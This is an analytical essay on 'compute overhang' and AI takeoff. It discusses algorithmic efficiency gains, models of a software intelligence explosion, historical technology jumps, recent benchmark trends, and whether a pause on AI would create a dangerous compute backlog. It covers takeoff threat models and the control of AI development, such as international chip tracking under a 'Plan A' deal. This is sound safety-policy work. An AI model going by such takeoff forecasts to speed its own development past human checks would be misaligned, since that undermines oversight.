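The researchers then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage rose from 7.9 times at a modest level of accuracy to 29 times at a higher one. This happens when one algorithm's errors fall faster with compute than another's. Let the old algorithm's error, above some unavoidable minimum, be aC^(−p) when it trains with compute C, and let the new algorithm's error be bC^(−q). To match the old algorithm, the new one needs a smaller amount C′ for which bC′^(−q) = aC^(−p). The gain in efficiency is therefore

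C / C′ = (a/b)^(1/q) × C^(1 − p/q)

The gain is the same at every scale if p and q are equal, and it grows with compute if q is larger. For example, if p/q is 3/4, 10,000 times as much compute makes the gain ten times as large.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to the compute that developers used in 2023. They could account for a total gain of about 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year. The gains in the table multiply to this total, apart from rounding.

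| Change | Gain at 2023's scale | Grows with compute? |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352 times | Yes |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7 times | Yes |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6 times | No |

The two changes whose gains grow with compute account for 88 percent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress has been less even than smooth trends suggest, with long periods of refinement between rare design changes.

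The evidence for premise 4 is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer had about a 77-fold advantage at the amount of compute developers used in 2017, when it appeared. Other researchers have estimated 20-fold to 60-fold. One invention has therefore come fairly close to the 100-fold example. But the 77-fold estimate compares a plain LSTM with a Transformer that includes later refinements, so the first users gained less. Much of the later gain appeared only as developers scaled up over several years.

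Gains that grow with compute also give developers a reason not to leave chips idle. A new algorithm may look unimpressive in small experiments, or even worse than the old one, and be clearly better only at a large scale. If developers leave compute unused for years, they may miss several such algorithms and then discover them all when they scale up. In the example with p/q at 3/4, the gain from switching algorithms is 3.2 times as large for a developer that also uses 100 times as much compute.

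The results are extrapolated a long way from models with at most 29 million parameters, and they cover inventions only up to 2023. Since then, developers have trained models to reason at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this was worth ten times as much pretraining compute, although the models cost more to run. Improvements made after the main training run can spread especially quickly, and some need no retraining. In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Davidson said that better fine-tuning, prompting and tool use often improved performance in some area as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and occasionally as much as an increase of more than twentyfold.

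Estimates of algorithmic progress range from 2.1 to 3.5 times a year, so algorithms take roughly four to six years to become 100 times as efficient. A single jump of that size would be larger than anything in the record since 2012. A tenfold jump would not exceed that record, but it would still matter. If training compute quadruples each year, a tenfold jump equals about twenty months of growth in training compute.

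### Could AI make many small discoveries quickly?

A jump could come from many small inventions if AI systems produce them fast enough to cause a software intelligence explosion. In the same 2023 talk, Davidson used a toy example to explain what that requires. One AI researcher spends three months writing three papers, and the results make the AI run twice as efficiently, so the same chips can now run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two finish it in two months, and progress speeds up even though discoveries have become harder. If it takes eight papers, they need four months, and progress slows down.

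The dividing line is whether each doubling of efficiency takes more than twice as much effort as the last. When it takes exactly twice as much, the returns to research, r, equal 1, where r is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. In the example, if the pattern continues, r is about 2.4 when the number of papers rises from three to four, and about 0.7 when it rises from three to eight.

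Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If AI did all the research, r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed the work, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. A developer could then make many model generations' worth of progress while its stock of chips hardly changed.

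AI systems already do a good deal of this research. At Anthropic, they wrote a low single-digit percentage of approved code in January 2025 and more than 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development they completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. They also have clear weaknesses. GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at both companies, conclude that the productivity gains are not yet large enough to start an intelligence explosion but are probably getting close. If a tentative extrapolation holds, AI could complete months-long research projects by the middle of 2028.

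Writing most of the code is not the same as doing most of the research, because the remaining tasks can hold everything up. Tadepalli (2026) builds this into a model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. With a fixed number of chips and human researchers, progress keeps accelerating only if two conditions hold:

λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1 − s)β) > 1

Here λ is how strongly extra research effort speeds up progress, and β is how quickly discoveries get harder. η is how strongly better technology raises the amount of research each chip can do, and μ is how quickly it shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. Finally, s is how easily more work on one research task can make up for less on another, and it lies between 0 and 1 in the model.

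Both conditions are needed. If AI became more efficient but learned no new tasks, more and more AI workers would wait for humans to finish the tasks AI still couldn't do. If AI learned new tasks without becoming more efficient, the same chips would have to cover more tasks.

Tadepalli estimates that the figure for learning new tasks is 3.45, well above 1, although the 95 percent interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. The figure for efficiency is 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurs in 49 percent of the simulations. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency improves, and existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. No explosion occurs in the fifth of simulations where efficiency improves most slowly, but one occurs in 85 percent of the fifth where it improves fastest.

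The 49 percent figure may be too high for two reasons. First, the model leaves out the compute needed to train new AI models and run experiments. Second, the historical data come from years in which compute grew quickly. If the compute needed to run AI has followed the pattern that Gundlach and colleagues found in training, some of the measured progress would not have happened with a fixed number of chips. On the other hand, past trends cannot capture a new kind of AI like the one Byrnes expects.

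### Can more researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

A million AI researchers may have plenty of ideas but no chips to test them on. The AI Futures Project's model includes this limit, but researchers disagree about how tight it would be. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily AI companies can replace experiments with thought. Its data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

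The idea is to see what companies did as computing became cheaper compared with researchers' pay. If K is research compute, H the number of staff, w the average wage and r the price of compute, then

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + a constant

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily a company can swap researchers for compute, or compute for researchers. Above 1, extra researchers can largely make up for missing compute. Below 1, progress stalls if only one of the two grows.

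Whitfill and Wu found a σ of 2.58, which means a software intelligence explosion is possible. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, a company with this elasticity uses about 380 times as much compute per researcher. But they also tried a version in which experiments must be nearly as large as the biggest training runs to be informative. The number of useful experiments is then proportional to research compute divided by training compute, and cheaper chips alone do not improve this ratio. In that version σ was −0.10, which is not statistically different from zero, so extra researchers would be almost useless without extra chips. An explosion would then require each discovery to make the next one so much easier that progress would explode even with a fixed number of human researchers, which they consider fairly implausible.

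We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024 implies that the company spent up to nine times as much on other research as on final training runs. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over the years, the estimate for large experiments could be badly off.

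Other evidence suggests that the answer depends on the kind of discovery. In Gundlach and colleagues' study, the inventions that mattered most are those whose value is hardest to see in small experiments, so researchers would probably need many chips to find another Transformer. Improving prompting and tools takes far fewer. Davidson suggests that AI researchers could also get more out of each experiment, for example by catching mistakes before it starts and stopping it as soon as the result is clear. Long training runs are a weaker obstacle than they seem. In Davidson's example, a developer whose algorithms have become 10,000 times as efficient can train for one month instead of three, which uses a third of the compute but still leaves a gain of more than 3,000 times.

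In the version with large experiments, using every chip for training could slow algorithmic progress. Suppose a developer uses 90 units of compute for research and 10 for its final run, which is enough for nine experiments as large as that run. If it moves half of the research compute to the final run, it has 45 units for research and 55 for training, so it can't run even one experiment at full size. Its next model is larger, but its algorithms improve more slowly, which would slow takeoff even if there were no spare chips to use up.

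Whitfill and colleagues, whose forecast ties AI's time horizon to compute, go further and treat experiments as the only source of better algorithms. The time horizon's growth rate is then

γ × (1 + λ/β) × the growth rate of research compute

where γ is how strongly the time horizon responds to effective compute, and λ/β is how strongly algorithms respond to experiments. Using OpenAI's own projections of its spending, in which growth slows after about 2028, they forecast that AI will complete month-long tasks half of the time in 2033. Simple extrapolation gives 2029. For 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years.

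If this model is right, premise 4 is nearly safe, because progress in algorithms cannot get far ahead of growth in chips. The evidence for the model comes from Whitfill and colleagues, who compared larger and smaller versions of two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Training methods hardly differed within each family, and time horizons rose with training compute in much the same way across both. This supports the value of γ, but the study did not test whether a large AI workforce could find better algorithms with the same chips.

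### Does scarce compute make algorithms better?

A shortage of chips may change what researchers look for. A developer that expects to have twice as many chips next year has good reason to work on methods that can use them, while one that expects no more chips can improve its models only by getting more out of those it has. Its researchers might then discover efficient methods they would otherwise have missed, and some of these might work even better once chips are plentiful again.

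The size of this effect could determine whether a shortage makes later progress faster or slower. If chips grow fourfold a year and efficiency threefold in an ordinary period, effective compute grows 144-fold in two years. If a shortage holds chips constant for those two years but pushes researchers to improve efficiency fourfold a year, effective compute grows 16-fold. If sixteen times as many chips then become available at once, it jumps to 256 times the starting level, compared with 144 times without the shortage. If the lack of experiments instead slows efficiency gains to twofold a year, the same release of chips raises effective compute to only 64 times the starting level.

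The lower figure seems more likely for large inventions. Gundlach and colleagues expect limits on compute to slow algorithmic progress, partly because researchers could not tell which methods work best at large scale. Companies already have strong reasons to look for efficient methods, which cut the cost of serving customers and free chips for research, so a shortage would have to lead them to something they would not otherwise find. A shortage could still speed up the search for smaller improvements, which researchers can test with little compute.

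## What do past technologies and recent AI show about jumps?

The overhang argument assumes that idle compute can cause a jump and that better algorithms will not. Past technologies give a rough idea of how often jumps happen and why, and test scores show how smoothly AI has improved since 2023.

### Ten large jumps in 38 trends

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology, from the speed of Atlantic crossings to the strength of explosives. According to the group's *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, researchers collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, and investigated some of those for which they could find data. Jumps are therefore probably more common in this sample than in technology generally.

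They measured each jump in years of earlier progress:

J = (new value − old value) / g − t

Here g is the earlier rate of progress per year and t is the number of years since the last record. Suppose a record stands at 600 units after rising by 2 units a year, and five years later somebody reaches 800. At the earlier rate, that rise of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took 5, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if a researcher judged it a clear departure from an established trend.

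Ten events caused jumps that were both large and robust.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ships | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
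| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

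These jumps occurred in 12 of the 38 trends. On average they accounted for about 14 percent of a trend's total progress, but each trend had only about a 0.1 percent chance of one in any given year. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, which uses a different sample and looser criteria, counts big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies.

The causes of past jumps matter more for AI than the averages do. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how progress on one measure can stay hidden until another measure crosses a threshold. The Wright brothers' first aircraft flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of an ocean liner, but could not cross an ocean. Sixteen years later, when an aircraft could first cross the Atlantic non-stop, it was about four times as fast as the best liner. This resembles an overhang, because the speed built up before anyone could use it for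 the crossing. An AI that could do every part of a research project except one might jump in the same way when it learned the last part.

Other jumps had different causes. Nuclear weapons used a newly discovered source of energy, and the United States spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars to develop them. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds. Its designer could get it built because someone was willing to pay for it and the technology did not have to change much. A jump to a much larger AI training run could happen for the same reasons.

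Jumps were more common in measures that were not the main purpose of a technology. Single features of products, such as the size of a ship, had 4.6 jumps of at least ten years per trend, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. General AI capability is a broad measure that thousands of people are trying to improve, so it probably jumps less often than the sample did. However, a jump was often the start of faster growth. The rate of progress changed sharply at least once in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a jump. So if AI did jump, that would be a reason to expect rapid progress afterwards too.

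The study's formula subtracts the time that has passed, so a jump that only makes up for lost time counts as zero. If a technology stood still for a century and then made a century's worth of progress in a day, AI Impacts would not record a jump. This limitation is especially important for the overhang argument.

### Has any other technology had an overhang?

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looks for that missing pattern. To count as an overhang, progress had to stop for an outside reason, such as a war or a ban, while an important input kept improving. That input then had to cause unusually fast growth once work resumed. Cases where progress stopped because engineers had run into a technical problem did not count.

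The researcher examined several hundred graphs from the earlier study of jumps and the Performance Curve Database, whose 135 entries mostly track a technology's cost and production. None was a clear example of an overhang, but the land speed record came closest. Progress stopped in 1939 as the Second World War diverted industry, and did not resume in earnest until 1963. In the meantime, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could get them only after 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose very quickly for two years, but they did not quite return to the pre-war trend before progress paused again.

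Progress in optical cables paused and then returned to its old trend. On a graph this looks more like an overhang, but the pause came from the technology itself, because one new generation of cable needed three changes to work together. Particle accelerators also alternated between slow and fast periods as physicists exhausted one design and moved to the next. Industrial methods improved while the United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, but the researcher could not find comparable production costs from before and after the ban.

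The naval treaties between the world wars may be another case. They limited warships while aircraft kept improving, and the United States built aircraft carriers very quickly once it was at war. But a country at war builds ships quickly even without a backlog, so it is hard to tell what the treaties contributed.

AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. When scientists ended their temporary halt on recombinant DNA experiments in 1975, they replaced it with strict guidelines. Investors and skilled workers may also leave a field during a ban, and the makers of its inputs lose a customer. Jet engines could keep improving without racing cars, which were a negligible part of their market, but AI is one of the main markets for graphics chips.

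A reader's comment on AI Impacts' blog makes the important objection that AI may be held back by compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. Most technologies are instead held back by the need for research into the technology itself, so stopping that research leaves nothing to catch up with when it resumes.

The land speed record supports this objection to some extent. A car's top speed depends heavily on its engine, and engines improved while record attempts stopped. The record then grew rapidly. This case is the most similar to AI in this respect, and it also had the most catch-up growth. Very few of the other graphs combine an outside pause with a main input that kept improving, so the hundreds of graphs without an overhang provide only a handful of real tests. The search is good evidence against treating overhangs as a general law of technology, but much weaker evidence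 about what would happen to AI.

### Hardware that waited for software

AI Impacts left out cases where hardware went unused because nobody yet knew how to use it. Computing has several such cases, and chess is one of the clearest. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer that examined about 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In 2006 better software let Deep Fritz beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, on a desktop computer that examined about 8 million positions a second, one twenty-fifth as many.

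The unused margin was larger than that. In 2020 Michael Hippke tested a modern program, Stockfish 8, at reduced speeds and estimated that it could have played at champion level on an ordinary desktop computer from 1994. Desktop machines did not beat a champion in a match until about twelve years later. If chip performance doubled every two years, the hardware of 2006 was about 64 times as powerful as the later software needed.

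Even so, chess programs improved smoothly. In the ratings that AI Impacts examined for 1984 to 2018, the largest jump, in 2007, was worth a bit over five years of earlier progress, according to its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. Programmers found the better methods one at a time, so they used up the margin over decades.

Image recognition researchers put spare hardware to use more suddenly. In 2012 a team at the University of Toronto trained a neural network called AlexNet for about six days on two graphics cards made for video games. The winning error rate in a yearly image-labelling contest had been 28.2 percent in 2010 and 25.8 percent in 2011. AlexNet cut it to 15.3 percent. At the earlier rate of 2.4 percentage points a year, that fall of 10.5 points would have taken about 4.4 years instead of one. AlexNet was therefore about 3.4 years ahead of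 the trend, though the trend is based on only two years of results.

AlexNet used only a small part of the hardware researchers could have assembled. OpenAI later calculated that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go-playing program. Chips that doubled in performance every two years would have accounted for only about a sevenfold increase. The remaining factor of roughly 40,000 came mostly from using more chips, using chips better suited to the work, and running them for longer. Developers took about five years to reach that scale, and trained many models along the way.

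The jump to GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, came mainly from spending money that was already available. Its predecessor, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters in February 2019. Nvidia built a model with 8.3 billion later that year, and Microsoft built one with 17 billion in early 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion, about ten times as many as Microsoft's. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3.2 × 10²³ operations by the 6ND rule. Outside estimates put the cost at about $5 million, while Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before. OpenAI could have paid for a run costing a hundred times as much if it had found enough chips and data. GPT-4 followed nearly three years later and, according to Altman, cost more than $100 million.

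Nobody used the whole margin at once in any of these cases. But in 2012 and 2020, developers were still finding out whether larger models were worth the money. They now expect larger models to be worth it, so they would probably use a new backlog of compute faster than they did then.

### How smoothly has AI improved since 2023?

Epoch AI combines scores on many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its September 2026 data, the best models gained about 6 points a year before developers trained them to reason at length, and 14 points a year afterwards. Since the start of 2025, the largest gap between one record-setting model and the next has been 3.2 points, between GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. That is less than three months of progress at 14 points a year, and is within the uncertainty of the two scores.

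The arrival of reasoning models in late 2024 was closer to a jump. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 4 points above the older trend, equal to almost eight months of progress at the earlier rate. By December, the full o1 model was more than 8 points above the trend, or about sixteen months ahead. Developers made these gains with existing chips, which they used for more reinforcement learning and longer answers. This is also evidence that a better method can release a software overhang.

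Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration in four measures of capability. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early data on each measure and checked how well they predicted later models' results. On three measures, two separate lines worked best, one for models without reasoning and one for models with it. The second line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at those tasks and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on such conditions. The speedup may not be general, because the three measures that accelerated rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers automatically.

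METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures AI's time horizon on software tasks at set success rates. Flare's *Anthropic Mythos, AI, and Cybersecurity* gives Claude Mythos, a family of Anthropic models, a time horizon of 16 hours at 50 percent success and 3 hours at 80 percent. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that progress accelerated by 40 percent on METR's measure in October 2024 and by 90 percent on Epoch's own index in April 2024, some months before the first reasoning models. The date found for a change depends on the measure and the curve fitted to it.

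Forecasts depend even more on the choice of curve, which past data barely constrain. METR's usual trend is exponential, but *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits the same kind of data with S-shaped curves, one for base models and one for reasoning. An S-curve rises quickly in the middle and then levels off, so this model predicts a plateau soon unless researchers make another breakthrough as large as reasoning. No plateau had appeared on Epoch's index by November 2026.

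AI's hacking ability has improved less smoothly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in November 2025 that the length of the cybersecurity tasks AI could complete was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of which measure how well a model can exploit software flaws. It puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. These jumps are tiny compared with the 100 years of progress that AI Impacts required for a large one. They can still matter, because seven months is a long time for anyone fixing software flaws. Anthropic at first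 gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so that they could fix their software.

Epoch found much weaker evidence of a jump in finding flaws than in exploiting them. In May 2026, the number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations was 262 percent above its 2025 level. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a code library that people had already searched with other AI tools.

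Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that in October Google DeepMind used an internal index to measure its AI progress and found a steady rate of improvement with no significant speedup, although AI was writing most of its production code. The company's new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and more organisational investment.

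### How a metric can create or hide a jump

A test score can jump while the underlying ability grows steadily. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that, on a very hard set of mathematics problems, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 percent, GPT-5.5 about 75 percent and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, 88 percent. The rise looks much less dramatic on Epoch's broader index, where the same models score about 150, 159 and 162.5.

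Epoch's mathematics index uses a formula that explains the difference. The chance that a model solves a problem is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the problem's difficulty, and a is how sharply success depends on ability. As a rough illustration, treat the whole test as one problem with b = 156.5 and a = 0.33. The formula then gives about 10 percent for Opus 4.5, 67 percent for GPT-5.5 and 88 percent for Fable 5, fairly close to the real scores. Five points of progress from 154 to 159 raise the score from 30 to 70 percent. The same progress from 140 to 145 raises it only from 0.4 to 2.2 percent, and most people would not notice.

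GPT-3 was an earlier example. OpenAI trained versions of several sizes, and their ability to predict text improved smoothly with size. But the second-largest version got three-digit subtraction right less than 10 percent of the time, while the largest, about 13 times its size, scored 94 percent. Google DeepMind's continuity assumption allows surprises like this as long as they are rare and narrow. A jump in subtraction is harmless, but a similar jump in the ability to break into computers would be dangerous even if average performance improved smoothly.

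A test can also hide a jump when models score close to its maximum. Many of the tests first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were nearly saturated, so the two models seemed about equal, but harder tests revealed the gap. Some evaluators had also tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5.

Whether a model looks like a jump also depends on the baseline. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger thezvi describes an analysis by Ramez Naam in which Mythos breaks the trend for Anthropic's own models but not the trend for all laboratories. On this reading, Anthropic had been behind OpenAI and caught up. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputed whether the analysis was meaningful. Similarly, Gemini 4 Argon was above trend on Google DeepMind's own index, but FutureSearch reports that it entered an outside ranking in ninth place.

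The size of a jump in older technologies also depends on the trend or measure used. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the even steeper curve that warships had been following. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the earlier trend in explosive energy per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear improvement in energy per dollar.

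Epoch recalculates its whole index as it adds models and tests, so even past scores can change. The original version of GPT-4 was at 126 in Epoch's September data but is at 122 on a newer chart by Globaia, which uses Epoch's data. The newer chart puts Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November 2026. Epoch's September trend projected about 168 for that month, with a 90 percent interval that reached about 174. The new model therefore appears to be about five months ahead of the trend, though some of that lead may come from the recalculation.

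### Why a smooth trend cannot predict what follows a pause

Since 2012 compute has grown while algorithms have improved, so the trend does not reveal how much each contributes.

Suppose a developer's compute grows fourfold a year and its best model gains 14 points a year on Epoch's index. Each doubling of compute might add 7 points, or extra compute might add nothing while researchers find ideas worth 14 points every year. Both explanations fit the past gains perfectly and predict another 14 points next year if nothing changes.

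The two explanations make very different predictions if the developer stops for two years while its compute grows 16-fold. If compute drives progress, the first full-size model after the pause can gain 28 points in one step, almost the entire gain from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025. If ideas drive progress and researchers stopped looking for them, the new model gains nothing. The actual gain would probably fall between these two predictions, but the smooth trend does not show where.

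Advocates of the overhang argument therefore can't cite steady progress as proof that using compute promptly prevents jumps, since progress might have been steady anyway. Nor can critics use it to prove that jumps don't happen, because nobody has yet let a large backlog of compute build up at the frontier of AI. AI Impacts doubted that extra hardware would cause a jump near AGI, because developers would already be using a great deal of it if it helped that much. It made an exception for a sudden opportunity to use more hardware, which it saw no particular reason to expect, but the end of a long pause could create one.

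Google DeepMind attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score partly to extra compute, which is weak evidence that compute can cause jumps. But the company increased its organisational investment at the same time, so even this case does not isolate the effect of compute.

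## Does pausing or slowing AI create a dangerous backlog of compute?

In policy debates, people mostly use the overhang argument to oppose pausing AI. How much AI capabilities would jump after a pause depends on whether chip production continues, what companies do with the chips during the pause, and how the pause ends.

### The case that a pause would backfire

The AI researcher Nora Belrose made this case in 2023, after an open letter that year had asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Belrose thought almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment came from a fast takeoff, in which people could not use well-tested AIs to help align slightly stronger ones. Belrose expected takeoff to be slow by default, partly because each further gain in capability takes a much larger increase in compute.

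A pause could change that. Most proposals in 2023, including the letter, covered software but not the development of better chips. Belrose expected governments to find chips much harder to restrict, since people also use them for games and science. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every 2.5 years. If that continued, chips would be 16 times as cost-effective after a ten-year pause and 256 times after twenty years, and developers could use the whole improvement as soon as the pause ended. Existing models would also get better during the pause, because cheaper chips would let them try more answers and check their own work.

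Governments could lift the limit gradually, but Belrose thought that would only partly solve the problem. Suppose the compute available for the largest training run quadruples every year, and a three-year pause holds the size of that run constant. Available compute is then 64 times what developers are allowed to use. If the limit afterwards rises 16-fold a year, the gap shrinks by a factor of four each year and closes in three years. This avoids a single jump, but the largest run still grows 16-fold a year during that time instead of fourfold. Belrose also doubted that politicians would manage such an orderly end to a pause.

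By Belrose's figures, better chips alone would create a large backlog only during a long pause. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, it grows by only 15 percent in six months. A short pause leaves a large backlog only if companies also keep buying many more chips. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, the six-month pause proposed in the letter would leave a twofold backlog.

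### Would the chips keep coming?

One critic of the overhang argument replied that a pause would reduce demand for nearly everything that drives AI progress. Chipmakers would spend less on research and factories, investors would fund fewer laboratories, and fewer people would enter the field. Much of this work also has to happen in sequence. A chipmaker cannot design new chips, build a factory for them and fill data centres with them all at once, so catching up after a pause might take nearly as long as ordinary progress would have.

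The critic, writing in August 2023, also pointed out that an overhang takes time from safety researchers only if developers use it up much faster than takeoff would otherwise have gone. If takeoff would otherwise have lasted two years, developers would have to use up the overhang within months, or a year at most, for researchers to lose much time. But the pause is certain to give researchers more time if dangerous AI would otherwise have arrived during it. The critic therefore wanted strong evidence before accepting that the harm from the overhang outweighs the benefit of the delay.

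Readers disagreed. Some said that chipmakers would still sell chips during a pause to gamers and to companies running existing models. One reader estimated that developers could do a training run 32,000 times larger after a three-year pause. The reader got this figure by multiplying a 64-fold gain from three new generations of chips, a 64-fold gain from algorithms and an eightfold rise in spending.

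The estimate is much too high because it assumes a new generation of chips every year, when Nvidia had been taking about two years per generation. Belrose's figure for hardware gives a 2.3-fold gain over three years. If algorithms improve by a factor of 2.1 to 3.5 each year, the range of estimates given earlier, they add a gain of 9 to 43 times. With the same eightfold rise in spending, the total gain is about 170 to 790 times. If the critic is right that spending would not grow, the total is about 20 to 100 times, and less if the pause also slows research on algorithms.

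Since 2023, AI has become one of the main markets for advanced chips, so a pause would affect chipmakers far more now than it would have then. But much of the demand now comes from customers who use finished models, and a pause on training would leave that demand in place. Data centres also take years to plan and build, and Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year. Many of the chips that arrived in the first year of a pause would therefore be for projects that companies had already paid for. A backlog would probably grow almost as fast as planned at first, then more slowly as investors lost interest. A pause of a year or two is too short for weaker demand to limit the backlog much.

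### When does a backlog become a jump?

A backlog does no harm while developers obey the rule that created it. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a rule on training compute can cause rapid progress later only if the rule ends suddenly or somebody evades it, and developers can then catch up to where they would have been without the rule.

Suppose AI capability would have risen by 10 points a year, but a pause stops progress for two years. If progress then resumes at the old rate, AI stays 20 points behind where it would have been, and there is no sudden jump. If developers catch up completely, AI gains those 20 points almost at once. AI Impacts expects something between the two. Knowing how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if somebody had trained a model of its size in 2018, with the methods of the time, would help narrow this down.

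AI progress is unlikely to catch up fully after a pause, because each advance helps produce later ones and a pause interrupts that process. Stronger models help researchers write code, supply data for later models, earn revenue, and attract investors and staff. Laboratories also learn from each training run, so a run of 10²⁸ operations goes better if the laboratory did one of 10²⁷ a year earlier.

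High limits are easier to enforce because inspectors can find training runs above 10²⁶ operations much more easily than runs above 10²⁰. But as chips improve, more organisations can reach any given limit. A rule that binds only one country may drive developers abroad, or leave them behind foreign rivals until the government panics and repeals it. A rule may also expire, or a court may strike it down. AI Impacts therefore recommends that lawmakers plan from the start for what follows a limit, such as gradual increases or safety tests for each training run.

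The effect of a rule that slows AI also depends on its scope. If it caps only the largest training runs, chips and algorithms both keep improving in the meantime. Some ways of slowing AI leave no backlog of compute. A tax on compute, for example, slows progress without setting any chips aside.

### Plan A lets compute grow while software waits

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which the group also calls Plan A, has become the main test case. It is a scenario in which a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its publication on 9 July.

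Under the deal described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips and track down existing ones, of which they are expected to find 98.5 percent. The chips would go to licensed data centres that both sides inspect. Companies would keep training models there, up to a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they would stop at AIs about as able as the best human experts and use them to work on alignment until they are ready to go further. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the economy would still roughly double every year in the meantime.

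The deal restricts algorithms much more than chips. Companies may research new algorithms but must publish them, and an international body decides which are too dangerous to use. Compute keeps growing, so AI improves mostly through larger versions of methods that people already understand. Large models that reason in readable text are probably safer than smaller, cleverer ones whose reasoning nobody can follow. A growing stock of legal chips also makes hidden ones matter less. If a country hides 1.5 percent of the world's chips and the legal stock then grows a hundredfold, the hidden share falls to about 0.015 percent.

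Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood. The plan keeps the world on the brink of a software intelligence explosion for years while adding the compute that would make one faster. Forethought starts from the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If C is the factor by which compute has grown, the explosion speeds up by

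5^(log₁₀ C)

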